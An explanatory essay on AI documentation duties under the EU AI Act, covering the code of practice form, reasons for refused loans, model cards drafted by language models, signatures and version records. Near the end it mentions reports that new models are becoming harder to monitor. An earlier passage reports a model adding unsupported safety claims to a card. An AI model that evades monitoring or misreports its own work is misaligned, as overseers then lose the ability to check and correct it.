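The European Union's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations", and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risks, as the Act defines them.

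Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of documentation for regulators, and Annex XII does the same for documentation for companies that build on the model. The Annex XII list includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (weights), maximum input size, licence and the origin of its training data.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, provide a form with a recommended length for each written answer. The recommended lengths add up to 3,020 words, about a quarter of an hour's reading. Different readers are entitled to different parts:

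| Item on the form | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (about 20 words) | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | a range | a range |
| Training process (about 400 words) | yes | yes | no |
| How the provider filtered and prepared the data (about 300 words) | yes | yes | yes |

Even the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the items intended for it only if it asks for them and needs them for its work. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to.

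The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove another way that its documentation is adequate.

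The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, a year after the duty to do so began.

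### Which answers depend on understanding the network

A provider can complete the whole form without knowing what its network has learned. The item closest to the network's workings is on training, where the provider describes the goal of the training and, if it applies, how much different parameters matter. In Oliver and Bommasani's sample answer, the weights start at random, the model learns to predict the next word, and further training on human preferences makes it more helpful. Someone could write all of that before the network had learned anything. The form's "decision rationale" covers the developers' reasons for their choices in training, not the model's reasons for an answer.

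The duty to convey capabilities and limitations is more demanding. A provider can meet it with tests, but only for the limitations that the tests reveal. A regulator who reads the resulting documentation, like a programmer who reviews a specification but not the code, can't see what the writer forgot to include. The form has no separate item for test results, although Article 53 requires them in the technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risks have further documentation duties under the code's safety chapter.

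A stricter rule would probably do more harm than this apparent loophole. If the law required a full account of what the weights do, no provider of a large model could comply honestly, and some would submit a plausible story instead. Providers can truthfully meet a more modest requirement to describe the training data and report test results, and inspectors can check their answers.

### Reasons for a refused loan

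*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. If a bank uses a model to refuse a woman a loan, she can't tell from the average accuracy on its card whether the model was right about her.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, however, that the main requirements for these systems don't apply until 2 December 2027.

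A bank can find some of the reasons its model refused a loan without understanding the model, by changing one item in the application at a time and running the model again. If the model approves the loan when the applicant's debts are £7,000 instead of £9,000, the bank can truthfully tell her that lower debts would have changed the decision. She can then pay off some of the debt, or tell the bank if its figure is wrong.

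The method can also miss the reasons entirely. If a low income and a recent missed payment are each enough for a refusal, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so neither seems to matter. The bank would have to change both at once, but an application with 30 items has 435 pairs to try, and some decisions may depend on three or more items together. A model that is readable by design, such as a short points table, would spare the bank this search. For decisions about individuals, that is a stronger reason to prefer a readable model than anything in the documentation rules.

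### Model cards written by a language model

Many models have incomplete cards or none at all, because writing them takes time. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to write them. Early results were poor. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) reported that models often gave memorised answers that weren't in the source papers and named datasets that didn't exist.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) repeated the attempt with newer models. They chose 48 popular models with detailed cards in English from the website Hugging Face. They removed the cards and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, along with any research paper about each model. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing.

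Two language models then judged whether each section agreed with the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and between one and three incorrect sections in each of the other 22. About 60 per cent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23 per cent were unsupported guesses, including one, based on a model's name, that the model specialised in a particular language. Most of the rest were citations that the judges couldn't verify, half of them because the researchers had removed or shortened the files.

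Some of the errors came from the original records. The paper on the speech-recognition model Whisper describes an input with 80 channels, but the configuration file for the version in the study lists 128, so a description based on the paper will give the wrong number of channels for that version.

The accuracy figures are probably too generous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the judges of its own work, and nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand. In another part of the study, an older Gemini model only had to rearrange the 48 original cards under standard headings. People checked the results and found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections (about 10 per cent). In the harder task, the language-model judges found errors in only about 2 per cent of sections. The newer model may have made fewer errors, or the judges may have been too lenient.

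Toma and colleagues consider the invented statements low-risk because they were mostly vague and easy to spot. Yet they were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations. In the rearranged card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the older Gemini model added claims about safety practices that were not in the original and that a regulator might rely on.

Omissions may matter more than errors. The caveats section was blank in 12 of the generated cards but only three of the originals. Developers often know about weaknesses they haven't recorded, and a language model can't recover them from the files. The language model also depended heavily on what people had already written. When the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 models that had them, the recommendations section was blank in 20 of the resulting cards.

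### Signing a document without reading it all

A signature can mean that the signer has read a document and believes it, or that the signer accepts responsibility if it is wrong. Only the first meaning requires reading every page. Finance directors sign company accounts without checking each receipt, because staff follow known procedures and can explain where a figure came from. A language model is a poor substitute for those staff because, when asked why it wrote a figure, it will produce a new explanation that may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the figure.

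The second meaning still applies. According to Mondaq, the Commission's requests to providers must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company could hardly excuse a false answer by saying that a language model had drafted it. Signatories to the code also commit to controlling the quality of their documentation, whether a person or a machine writes it.

Reading a sample of a document would give its signer some assurance. Suppose the signer reads ten random pages out of 300. If 60 of the 300 pages contain errors, the signer has about a 90 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If only three do, the chance is about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a generally careless document, but it is unlikely to find a single false safety claim. The signer should read every statement about safety, limits and intended use, compare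 each with its source, and state on the document which parts nobody has read. Otherwise readers will reasonably assume that the signer has read all of it.

### What would be lost without the records

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to summarise patients' letters, and in May the staff notice that it has begun to leave out allergies. If version records show that the provider released an update on 3 May, an engineer can run the same letters through the old and new versions. If only the new one omits the allergies, the fault lies in the update. Without those records, the clinic might blame its own scanner or a change in how doctors write.

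The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation of a high-risk system to give the provider's name, the system's version and its relation to previous versions. The form for general-purpose models has space for any earlier model that the provider modified, so an investigator can find out whether a fault came from that model. It also has space for a hash, a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the model runs only on the provider's computers, the provider can give a web address instead, but this is weaker evidence because the provider can change the model behind the address. Signatories to the code must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale, but the engineer's test also requires the old model.

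A written claim also gives users something to compare with their own experience. If the provider states in its card that one summary in 100 has a serious error, the clinic should expect about three in 300. If it finds 12, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, since that many would occur less than once in 10,000 such samples. The provider may have tested the system on easier letters, or it may have exaggerated. Without a written claim, the provider could say that it had never promised anything better.

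The same card can help decide who was at fault. If it included a warning against using the system on handwritten letters and the clinic used it on them anyway, the clinic bears much of the responsibility. The provider is mainly responsible if it knew about the problem and left it off the card. An investigator can settle this from dated documents without knowing which weights caused the system's omission.

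### Long documents as a show of scrutiny

Critics object that a thick document can make a model look well examined when nobody outside the company has examined it. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and few readers have time to question them. In an open letter to European leaders, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

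The usual reply is that a document doesn't need many readers to be useful. One specialist who finds a false figure can publicise it, and a company can't easily deny a figure it has put in writing. Regulators can also use documents as a starting point for questions. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had acknowledged about Astra.

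The reply works best for claims that outsiders can test. Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it makes a certain kind of mistake, but its answers don't reveal exactly how much computing power went into training it or which tests the developer ran but didn't report. Writing more about those facts adds little unless an inspector can see the underlying records. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models so that it doesn't have to rely on the providers' word alone, though in September it would not give details.
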